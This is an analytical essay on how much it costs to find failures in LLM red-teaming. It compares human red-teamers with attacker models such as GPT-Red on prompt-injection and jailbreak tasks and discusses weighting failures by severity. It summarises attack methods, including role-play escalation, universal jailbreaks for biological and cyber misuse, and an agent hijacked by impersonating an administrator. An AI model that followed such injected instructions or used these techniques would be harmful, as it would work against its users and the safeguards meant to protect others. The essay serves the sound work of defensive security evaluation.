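Each pair of attacker and target has its own discovery curve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how attack success depends on the difference in capability between the two, using more than 600 pairs of 22 attacker models and 29 targets. They first retrained the attackers to remove their refusals, because a capable model that refuses to write attacks would look like a weak attacker.

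Each attacker tried 50 harmful requests with up to four methods that imitate human tactics, such as role-play and gradual escalation. A request counted as beaten if any of up to 25 attempts worked, so the success rates here are per scenario. Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, as the measure of capability. If the attacker scores *a* and the target *t*, the capability gap is

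$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

More capable models were better attackers, and success fell steeply once the target was ahead. When the target was very far ahead, the success rate never exceeded 20%. With *A* for the success rate, the median trend across targets was

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

By this formula, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds in 31% of scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues used it to forecast how human red-teamers would perform, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. Against a target that scored 95%, the forecast success rate is 11%. If 25 attempts cost the same in both cases, each successful scenario would cost about three times as much as against an equally capable target. The cost keeps rising as targets improve, unless the attacker improves too. That would favour attacker models over time, because a developer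 can replace a model with a stronger one more easily than it can retrain its staff.

However, no people took part, and an exam score is a strange way to represent a person. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse tricks from one harmful request to the next, while the study's automated attacks started over each time. A small model trained specifically to attack could also do much better than its exam score suggests. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, apparently because of their safety training.

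Automated red-teaming might also save money by using a cheaper judge during the attack. Panfilov and colleagues tested one attack method with two fairly weak attackers and found that a better judge helped to pick out the best prompt but hardly changed the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 25 attempts. They conclude that an expensive judge is unnecessary inside the loop, because a separate judge can select the successes afterwards. Judging accounted for more than half of AutoRISE's cost, so the saving could be large, although AutoRISE relies on its judges' scores to steer the search.

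In data from human attackers, capability matters much less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success rates in the later Arena, which also corresponds to about 10% of the variation. With 13 models, that correlation was not statistically significant.

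These results are compatible with the capability-gap trend. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a model with about a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, while the competitions mostly used large recent models, and a correlation usually looks weaker over a narrower range. The competitions also tested attacks on agents instead of requests for harmful text. But a developer choosing a red-teaming budget is probably working with a large recent model, and for those models the gap in exam scores seems to predict cost poorly. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

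### From ten minutes to seven hours

That effort has made some failures much more expensive to find. The institute's experts tested two leading models, released six months apart, for a *universal jailbreak* in biological misuse, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the labour cost would have risen from about $17 to over $700.

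Part of that increase comes from comparing two different kinds of work. The expert testing the earlier model found and applied an attack that was already public, while the experts testing the later one had to invent an attack. The $17 covers looking up a known failure and excludes whatever the original discoverer spent. Fixing known attacks does raise the marginal cost, because testers must pay for discovery again, but the increase doesn't show that inventing an attack has become 40 times harder.

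Xander Davies, who works on the institute's red team, calls time-to-attack "a pretty rough metric". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a single model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer who used the seven-hour figure to budget for a less protected kind of harm could overestimate the cost many times over.

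Experts also needed hours to break strong defences in later tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests. This is slightly less than the earlier seven hours, but the two tests covered different harms, so they can't show a trend.

Recording the time well is difficult. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of a system that screens conversations with a model for harmful content. Participants submitted jailbreaks with estimates of how long each had taken to develop. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight harmful questions, its answers scored at least half as high as those of a model without safeguards. The researchers counted queries only from participants whose refusal rate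 was above 5%, because some people might have been using their access for other purposes. That filter makes the query count more meaningful, but the reported times still leave out the hours of people who gave up without submitting anything.

Other testers estimate the cost in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

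Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* gives a different impression of the same OpenAI model. According to its account of OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost far less than $14,000. OpenAI says it mitigated the reported attacks before releasing the model, so FAR.AI may have faced a harder target. The two teams also used different attacks. FAR.AI's figure is a lower bound for the methods it tried, and a better method could bring the cost down quickly. In February 2026 the institute introduced one candidate, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

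## Published comparisons of people and attacker models

Three published studies compare people with automated attackers on the same tasks. In OpenAI's test of GPT-Red, the attacker model beat people by a wide margin. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, a large group of contestants beat an automated search. On a public puzzle site run by Dreadnode, users who automated their attacks solved more puzzles than users who typed theirs by hand. None of these studies reports what both sides spent, so readers have to estimate the cost per failure from prizes, queries and hours.

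### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red learned by *self-play*, training against defender models that were learning at the same time. In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, and GPT-Red is given a harmful goal and one place where it may plant text, such as the body of an e-mail. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final attack. It gets no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, it gets a reward for achieving the goal, and the defender gets one for resisting and finishing its task.

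OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. It does not say how much this cost. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, the researchers had been working on GPT-Red for more than a year.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI switched to many defenders. The researchers later took attacks that an early version of the attacker had found against one of nine models and tried them on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker was finding weaknesses specific to each model. This result is more encouraging for training against many targets than Tava's experiment with one slowly changing target.

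### What the 84% and 13% measure

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. In its July 2026 post, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The accompanying paper calls the same result an average attack success rate, which leaves it unclear what the 13% is averaged over. It can't be the contestants' success rate per attempt, because in the Arena's own results even the weakest of the 13 models failed only 8.5% of the time. It also can't be the share of scenarios that at least one contestant beat. Dziemian and colleagues found that this share was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 35%, so it was at least 35% for GPT-5.1.

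The 13% is most likely the share of individual human-written attacks that worked. OpenAI describes the dataset as scenarios that already contain human attacks, and its researchers replaced each one with an attack written by a model. In the Arena as a whole, 12.8% of the attacks that contestants submitted for judging succeeded (8,648 of 67,634), so 13% is a plausible rate for single attacks.

If so, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with the average human entry. The contestants' combined result against GPT-5.1 was between 35% and 100% of scenarios, so it could have been higher than GPT-Red's 84%.

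### Conditions in the Arena and in the replica

The contestants and GPT-Red attacked the same model in the same set of scenarios, but under different conditions. Contestants chose freely among anonymised models and scenarios. GPT-5.1 was added only in the second of the two main waves and received fewer than 9,000 of the 271,588 attempts. GPT-Red attacked one fixed target after a long training run against other OpenAI models.

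GPT-Red may also have had more information than contestants. In training, it could test drafts on the defender and often received the defender's token probabilities and feedback from judge models. Contestants had only the agent's response and the verdict on attacks they submitted. OpenAI's description of its test also doesn't mention the Arena's usual requirement that the agent's final reply hide the attack. If the replica dropped this requirement, GPT-Red had an easier task.

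The Arena gave the agent only one turn to respond. This format suits GPT-Red, which is not great at attacks that unfold over a conversation, according to MIT Technology Review. Human attackers would have little trouble with those. GPT-Red is also weaker with images, and people still find attacks it misses. One way OpenAI uses it is to search for variations on attacks that people have invented.

OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. OpenAI built the attacker and the target, and ran the test. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at CSET, called the results "very promising" in an interview with MIT Technology Review but expected human expertise to remain very important.

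### Queries and tokens

OpenAI doesn't report the number of queries for either the 84% or the 13%, and a query would be a poor measure of effort anyway. In a separate OpenAI experiment, the same attacker succeeded more often when it read each reply and revised its attack than when it used the same number of queries for independent tries. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

GPT-Red can also write programs that send queries in bulk. In one example, its script sent five versions of an attack to the target five times each, so one step by the attacker produced 25 replies. Counting only the attacker's steps would miss much of the target's computation.

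OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5, which had no training in attacking, on the Arena scenarios. It roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and did considerably better when it could test its attacks. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of calls to the target, though it tended to make more. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit from an ordinary model that can query the target, without paying for attack training. If a single attack by GPT-5.5 cost ten cents (an invented figure) and 13% succeeded, each success would cost about 77 cents.

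Another test comes closer to measuring cost. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent, built on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Both attackers could choose which scenario to attack next and use what they had learned in earlier ones. OpenAI ran each attacker three times and plotted the number of successful attacks against the number of tokens used.

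The comparison of GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is a discovery curve with tokens in place of dollars. Since GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, a token probably costs about the same from either model. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, so training seems to have saved little on those. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. The comparison leaves out the target's tokens and the cost of training, and no people took part.

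### Can GPT-Red's cost per failure be calculated?

Fewer than 9,000 of the Arena's attempts were against GPT-5.1, so a rough estimate for the cost of the human attacks on it is a proportional share of the $40,000 in prizes, or less than about $1,330. This excludes the unpaid hours and the cost of running the contest.

GPT-Red's cost per scenario depends almost entirely on how much of the training cost is assigned to red-teaming. If the replica had 37 scenarios, 84% of them would be 31. Charging all of a $5 million training run (the invented figure used earlier) to this test would put the cost at about $161,000 for each of those 31 scenarios. Charging none of it leaves only the running costs, which OpenAI hasn't published. A cost ratio based on these figures could therefore favour either people or GPT-Red.

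The cost per success also depends on the target. When OpenAI repeated the exercise against newer models, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4% for GPT-5.6. If this rate and the earlier 84% measure the same thing, each success would take at least 21 times as many attacks. The rate for GPT-5.6 was higher when OpenAI tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that more than 90% of these worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6.

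OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so part of the decline may reflect training against this attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the Arena dataset, apart from one apparent success that OpenAI attributes to a grading error. But people wrote those attacks for older models in 2025, so the result doesn't show how many attempts, or how much money, a new group of people would need to break GPT-5.6.

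### Twenty-nine scenarios with people and a search algorithm

Nasr and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about people nine months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. Milad Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper. The earlier study mainly tested whether 12 published defences could withstand attackers who adapted to them. For 29 scenarios, it had results from both an online competition and an automated search.

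The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks with simulated tools. Many of them added a defence, such as a filter that tries to detect planted instructions. The search used the team's genetic algorithm, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training for this work, suggested the alterations and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search was limited to 800 queries per scenario.

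| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 29 of 29 (100%) |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | About 22 (75%) |
| Automated search | 20 (69%) |
| Two other individuals who tried all 29 | Fewer than the search |

The 100% is the combined result of a large group. A scenario counted as broken if any one of the people who tried it succeeded, and usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario. The search was run only once, without restarts, and its results vary a lot from run to run. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, two runs would break 90% of them and three would break 97%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others.

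The best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than the search. The three who tried every scenario in this open contest were probably keener than most. Nasr and colleagues also note that people put more effort into some scenarios than others, and that giving everyone the same number of attempts would have made the result more reliable. The evidence suggests that a dedicated contestant and an untrained search performed about equally well.

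Contestants were handicapped by not knowing the names of the models or whether a defence was present. Their attacks also had to let the agent finish the user's ordinary task, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal. In their main results, the researchers counted any human attack that achieved the attacker's goal, although contestants had been trying to meet both requirements.

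### Prizes and the cost of an attempt

The competition paid $14,600 in prizes for the top seven places, from $8,000 for first to $250 for seventh. It also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Each success scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the attack. Contestants therefore had a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked, which uses time and queries without revealing a new failure.

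If each of the 29 scenarios carried a $200 prize, the prizes would total $20,400, or about $703 per scenario. This estimate assigns all the ranked prizes to those 29 scenarios, although the contest included others. As with HackAPrompt, it leaves out the contestants' unpaid time.

The search has a query limit but no published cost. The 29 searches could have used at most 23,200 queries in total. If each query cost five cents, a made-up price that includes the models that wrote and scored the attacks, that many queries would cost $1,160, or $58 for each of the 20 scenarios the search broke. By this calculation, people cost about 12 times as much per scenario, but they also broke nine that the search didn't.

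Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why human and automated attempts are hard to compare. First, contestants range from beginners to experts, and some may submit large numbers of attacks with little thought, possibly using scripts, so the average human attempt can make people look less capable than they are. Second, automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, but they may still find more failures or take less time. People write slowly, and their speed is a poor measure of how well their attacks work.

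Human success rates can be misleading, as the competition's own data show. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter seems unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who attacked each version and how often they reused attacks that worked.

The number of queries per success also depends on when the search stops. Nasr and colleagues say it mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. In their wider set of AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude failed searches, so they have the same problem as quoting only the cost of successful runs.

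One of the hardest combinations was GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust. The search succeeded 47% of the time, with a median of 73.5 queries. If the median stands in for the average and every failed search used all 800 queries, each success took about 976 queries:

$$73.5 + \frac{0.53}{0.47} \times 800 \approx 976$$

Stopping at 200 would reduce this to about 300, if few successes came later. A developer could therefore cut the cost per success by more than two-thirds without improving the attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, regardless of cost.

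### Scripts and typing on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied Crucible, Dreadnode's free puzzle site, where users try to make protected models reveal hidden information. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles that involved language models. Users could type their attempts into a chat window or send them from a program, and the site supplied sample code.

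Users who automated some or all of their attempts at a puzzle solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for users who typed every attempt. A case is one user working on one puzzle, with any number of attempts. About 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

An "automated" session on Crucible may have used a script written by a person rather than an attacker model. In one automated session, the 614th attempt got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table, after hundreds of small variations on the wording. More than half of the automated cases (187 of 347) also included sessions in which the user typed. The success rate was 76.9% for purely automated cases and 63.1% for mixed ones. The study therefore compares people who used automation with people who didn't, not people with attacker models.

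Dreadnode inferred whether users had worked manually or with automation instead of asking them. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models to sort less obvious sessions. These rules can influence the results because quick solutions tend to be labelled manual. Someone who solves a puzzle in five tries will probably count as manual, even if a short script made the attempts.

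### Who chooses to automate

Users decided when to automate, so the two groups differed from the start. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes. Users therefore write scripts mostly for harder puzzles, which should lower the success rate for automation. But users who write scripts are probably also more skilled and persistent than those who try a few prompts and leave, which would raise the rate.

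The manual group probably contains most of the casual visitors. The typical user made 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved a puzzle. People willing to write code might do better than casual visitors even if automation were no better than typing. The data can't show how much of the 22-point gap comes from automation itself.

Comparing results within a single puzzle reduces the problem of differing difficulty, but many puzzles have so few automated cases that a handful of users can change the result. On a puzzle called "deeptweak", typing by hand never worked and automation succeeded 56% of the time. On "extractor", the most popular puzzle, typing did slightly better, succeeding 33% of the time compared with 27% for automation. Users also chose whether to automate, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

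Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it builds automated red-teaming tools, including the agent used against Llama Scout. It counted mixed cases as automated, but this doesn't seem to have exaggerated the gap. Including those cases lowered the automated success rate from 76.9% to 69.5%, and moving them to the manual group would raise the manual rate by less than a percentage point.

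### Faster solutions and missing hours

Manual attacks were often faster than automated ones when they succeeded. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe manual solutions as about 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of those two medians is 7.7. The difference varied between puzzles, and automation was faster on some.

Solve times run from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including any breaks, so averages and medians can differ greatly. On the puzzle "whatistheflag4", the median was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation. The averages were 321 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with automation, probably because some people left the puzzle and came back days later.

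These figures, like the human times for the AIRTBench puzzles, are a poor basis for estimating labour costs. They also leave out any time a user spent writing a script before the first attempt, which could be the largest expense in an automated attack.

The numbers of attempts are uncertain too. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual session. At that rate, the 868 automated sessions would include about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for the whole study. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions could have averaged only about 72 attempts.

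On that assumption, each solved puzzle took roughly 50 attempts by hand and 260 with automation. At a hypothetical one cent per attempt, the computation would cost 50 cents by hand and $2.60 with automation. At $50 an hour, half an hour spent writing a script would add $25, and even a few minutes of typing would cost about as much as the computation, or more. The Crucible data can't provide a useful cost per failure because they omit working hours, which would affect the total far more than the number of attempts.

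### Why the results disagree

Crucible measured a choice between ways of working, but GPT-Red and the search by Nasr and colleagues both competed with people on prompt-injection scenarios. They appear to give opposite answers:

| | GPT-Red test | Search test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | October 2025 |
| Automated attacker | Built on GPT-5.5, with extensive attack training | Gemini 2.5 Pro in a search, with no attack training |
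| Target | GPT-5.1 | Several models, many with added defences |
| Automated success rate | 84% | 69% |
| Human success rate | 13% | 100% |
| What the human rate counts | Probably single attacks | A success by any contestant |

The automated attackers' success rates differ by 15 percentage points and the human rates by 87, so most of the disagreement comes from the human results. Pooling human attacks can explain much of it. If each attack has a 13% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attacks would succeed 94% of the time, so equally skilled people could score 13% by one measure and over 90% by the other.

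Counting people differently can reverse the result of the search test. The search lost to the contestants as a group and to the best individual, but it beat the other two contestants who tried every scenario. The available figures aren't enough to tell whether GPT-Red would have beaten the contestants as a group.

OpenAI used a newer model to attack an older one, and Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks generally succeed more often when the attacker is more capable than the target. GPT-Red also had extensive practice on similar tasks. Training doesn't fully explain the results, though, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 also beat the human average once it could query the target.

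The search's 69% success rate also depends on the target model. In the wider AgentDojo tests, Nasr and colleagues report that the search succeeded every time against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but between 47% and 81% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. With more Gemini scenarios and fewer GPT-5 Mini ones, the search could have outperformed the best individual.

### An equal-effort comparison

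A fair test would use a target that neither side has attacked before. The organiser would assign the scenarios, so that people couldn't avoid the difficult ones, and give both sides the same information about the target model and its defences. The same rules would define a failure for both sides. The people checking the results wouldn't know whether a person or a model had written each attack.

Each side would then get the same budget for every scenario, whether or not it succeeded. An organiser with $400 could hire an expert for four hours at $100 an hour or buy 8,000 automated queries at the invented price of five cents each. The expert's paid hours would include reading, thinking and writing scripts, and each side would pay for the target's replies from its own budget. The two sides could make different numbers of attempts, since one careful human attack might reasonably cost as much as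 hundreds of automated ones.

People could use scripts or language models if the computation came out of their budget. The organiser would have to treat this as a separate method from the start, whereas Dreadnode had to label its users as human or automated afterwards. The cost of training an attacker would appear separately.

Pooling has to work the same way for people and attacker models. If five people each get $400 and a success by any of them counts, the attacker model should get five separate $400 runs, which brings the cost to $2,000 per scenario on each side. Recording the successes at $50, $100, $200 and $400 would also help, because an attacker model might lead early by finding easy failures while the expert is still reading the instructions, and then fall behind.

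The number of scenarios matters as much as the budget per scenario. A study would need about 875 scenarios per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 69% and 75%, if each side worked on its own set. At $400 a scenario, that is $350,000 per side. Giving both sides the same scenarios could reduce the number, but 29 would still be far too few for such a small gap. For a difference as large as that between 84% and 13%, about ten per side would usually be enough.

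## Weighting failures by severity and novelty

A test with equal budgets can still mislead if it counts a rude reply and a working piece of ransomware as one failure each. One remedy is to give every failure a weight that reflects how much it matters. The *weighted cost* is total spending divided by the sum of the weights:

$$\text{weighted cost} = \frac{C}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of distinct failure *i*. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average cost.

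Suppose a developer spends $10,000 on an attacker model, which finds 200 minor failures and two severe ones, and $30,000 on human red-teamers, who find 10 minor failures and eight severe ones. The table shows the weighted cost of each method if a minor failure has a weight of 1 and a severe failure has the weight in the left-hand column. All of these figures are invented.

| Weight of a severe failure | Attacker model | People | People's cost divided by the model's |
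|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $49.50 | $1,667 | 34 |
| 10 | $45.45 | $333 | 7.3 |
| 100 | $25.00 | $37.04 | 1.5 |
| 295 | $12.66 | $12.66 | 1 |
| 1,000 | $4.55 | $3.75 | 0.8 |
| Severe failures only | $5,000 | $3,750 | 0.75 |

The attacker model ranges from 34 times cheaper than people to a third more expensive, depending on the weight. The rows compare the same two exercises and differ only in the weight applied.

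### The break-even weight

The *break-even weight* is the weight of a severe failure at which both methods cost the same. Calling it *w*, the two weighted costs are equal when

$$\frac{10{,}000}{200+2w} = \frac{30{,}000}{10+8w}$$

Multiplying out and dividing by 10,000 gives 10 + 8*w* = 600 + 6*w*, so *w* is 295. Above that weight, people are cheaper.

For any two exercises, let *C* be the spending, *m* the number of minor failures and *s* the number of severe ones, with subscripts for people and the model. The break-even weight is

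$$w^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{people}}\,m_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{model}}\,m_{\text{people}}}{C_{\text{model}}\,s_{\text{people}} - C_{\text{people}}\,s_{\text{model}}}$$

The numerator is positive if the attacker model finds minor failures more cheaply, and the denominator is positive if people find severe ones more cheaply. If the attacker model finds both kinds more cheaply, no weight makes people the cheaper choice.

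Severe failures are usually few, so one more or one fewer can change the break-even weight a lot. If the attacker model had found one severe failure instead of two, the break-even weight would be 118. If it had found three, each would have cost $3,333, less than the $3,750 for each one people found, and there would be no break-even weight. So a reviewer's decision about one borderline finding can matter more than whether a severe failure is worth 100 minor ones or 300. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, and they would probably have disagreed about severity too.

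### Where severity weights come from

To weight failures by severity, a developer can start with a *harm rubric*, a written guide for scoring how harmful a reply is. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red to write jailbreaks, it used rubrics that measured how close a reply came to the most harmful answer possible under the relevant policy. OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation or a similar change, because the reply would give the user no materially new information.

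Such a score works only within one type of harm. A reply that is nearly as bad as possible on petty fraud may still be far less dangerous than a partial answer about biological weapons. Someone therefore has to decide, separately from the rubric, how the types of harm compare.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale in software security, rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and what it exposes. The scale works fairly well for an agent that leaks private e-mails, but it is little help with a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

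CVSS scores are also better for ranking failures than for weighting them. If a minor failure scores 2 and a severe one scores 9, using the scores as weights makes the severe failure worth 4.5 minor ones, and the attacker model in the illustration would be about 14 times cheaper than people. No two scores between 1 and 10 could produce a weight of 295, so the attacker model would come out cheaper whatever scores the failures received.

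*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a different approach, used by Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers. Defenders and criminals need the same security tools, so the topic of a conversation is a poor guide to its harm. Scale's graders therefore score the request and the response separately. They score the request before reading the response, because the same request looks more malicious next to a dangerous response and more innocent next to a harmless one.

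The graders then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

The two scores together determine the severity, which is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, because three harmless-looking answers can add up to a working tool. This affects both the severity and the count, since the three answers are counted as one failure.

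These levels still need weights. With arbitrary weights of 100, 10 and 1 for P0, P1 and P2, the same scanner would count 100 times as much in one conversation as in the other.

Scale's headline results leave out severity, so they don't show how many violations were critical. In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts, and a judge model marked each reply as a violation or not. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. The two best closed models each stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

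Oathout and colleagues argue that excessive refusals do little good, because an attacker can turn to a more permissive model. By the same reasoning, a closed model's failure is less severe if an open model already gives the same help. But then the severity of an old failure would fall whenever somebody released a more permissive model, and a cost per failure might need recalculating after only a month.

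Safeguards outside the model also affect severity. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its GPT-Red tests overstates what real attackers could achieve, because it leaves out the protections around the model. A failure should get a lower weight if a separate filter in the finished product would stop the attack.

A harmless demonstration can reveal a serious weakness. In one successful attack tested by Nasr and colleagues, the goal was only to make an agent send a friendly e-mail to an address the attacker had chosen. In another, the goal was to delete a file. The e-mail itself does no damage, but an outsider who can send it from a user's account could probably send a harmful one. Reviewers should weight failures by what the weakness allows, although this takes more judgement than scoring what happened in the test.

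### Thresholds and separate figures

Developers can avoid choosing a weight by setting an expert threshold and counting only the failures above it. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, for instance, a jailbreak had to work on more than five of eight harmful questions to count as high-risk. An attack that worked on exactly five would not have counted, even though a small change might have made it work on a sixth.

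A threshold gives minor failures a weight of zero, as in the last row of the table above, where human red-teamers cost $3,750 per severe failure and the attacker model costs $5,000. Ignoring the 200 minor failures is reasonable for a release decision but wasteful if the developer wants training data.

Another option is to report severity and cost separately. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI penetration-testing agents in *From Controlled to the Wild*. Their protocol tracks severity alongside cost, running time, false positives and duplicates. They tried it on three practice targets in which security researchers had listed 108 vulnerabilities. A judge model matches each finding to the list, and an algorithm then pairs findings with vulnerabilities so that each vulnerability counts at most once. An agent therefore can't raise its severity score by reporting the same critical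 flaw repeatedly.

One of the targets came from a benchmark in which an agent normally succeeds by capturing a single flag. The researchers listed 20 vulnerabilities in that target. An agent could get full marks by capturing the flag through one of them without noticing the other 19, some of which might be more serious.

Conde and colleagues also recommend recording when an agent finds each vulnerability. If most discoveries come early, a developer can shorten later runs and save money. That decision should also depend on severity, because cutting the second half of a run might lose only 10% of the findings, but those could include the most serious ones.

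### What a bounty price measures

Weighting failures by their bounty prices can misstate severity, because the dollar figure a sponsor puts on each kind of failure can reflect several things besides harm. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biosafety jailbreak to $50,000 in July 2026, but the harm such a jailbreak could do had presumably not doubled. More likely, the jailbreaks had become harder to find, or OpenAI wanted more people to look for them.

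The minimum reward needed to attract a skilled attacker depends on how hard a jailbreak is to find, whether it produces a rude poem or instructions for a weapon. Suppose the attacker could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and would spend seven hours on each attempt. A reward of $700 would be enough if success were certain. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the reward has to be about $7,000.

Some prizes have little to do with harm or difficulty. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, whatever the attacker's goal was, and a contestant could take the prize from the current leader by finding a shorter one. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation, but because the prize depended on length, the $200 does not measure an attack's severity.

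Using bounty prices as weights also makes the calculation circular. Suppose a bounty pays $500 for a minor failure and $50,000 for a severe one, so the developer gives them weights of 1 and 100. Ten minor failures and two severe ones would cost $105,000 and have a total weight of 210, which is $500 per unit of weight. A hundred minor failures alone would cost $50,000, which is also $500 per unit. Every possible result gives $500, before overheads, so the weighted cost can't show whether the bounty found anything serious.

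A bounty gives a rough lower limit on how much the sponsor values a discovery. OpenAI would presumably not offer $50,000 for a jailbreak unless learning about it was worth at least that much to the company. But that value includes avoiding embarrassment, and it may leave out much of the harm to everyone else.

### New to whom?

Novelty also depends on whether a failure is compared with what the developer has seen, what has been published or what testers have already reported in the same exercise. If a tester gets the bakery's chatbot to reveal the secret ingredient by asking for a poem, the trick may be new to the bakery but familiar to anyone who reads papers on jailbreaks. If another tester reported it that morning, it would be a duplicate within the exercise.

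A familiar technique can still reveal a failure that a developer badly needs to know about. MetaSecAlign is a model that its developers trained to resist prompt injection, and a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it only 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search that adapted its attacks to the target and raised the success rate to 96%, revealing failures that were new to anyone who had relied on the 2% figure. Yet when they looked over the search's strategies, they noticed none that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

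GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine is a similar case. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do real jobs, had installed an AI-run vending machine called Vendy in OpenAI's office. Vendy chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three.

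The attack worked by impersonating a trusted administrator. Contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had used the same idea, so this attack would add little or nothing to a count of new techniques. But a real shop owner would care much more about the 50-cent prices than about whether the trick was original.

Multiplying severity by novelty is risky because a severe failure with no novelty would get a weight of zero, even if the developer had known about it for a year and never fixed it. Severity alone is a better basis for deciding whether to release a model. Novelty is more useful for deciding which discovery method to fund next, because rediscovering a known failure adds little.

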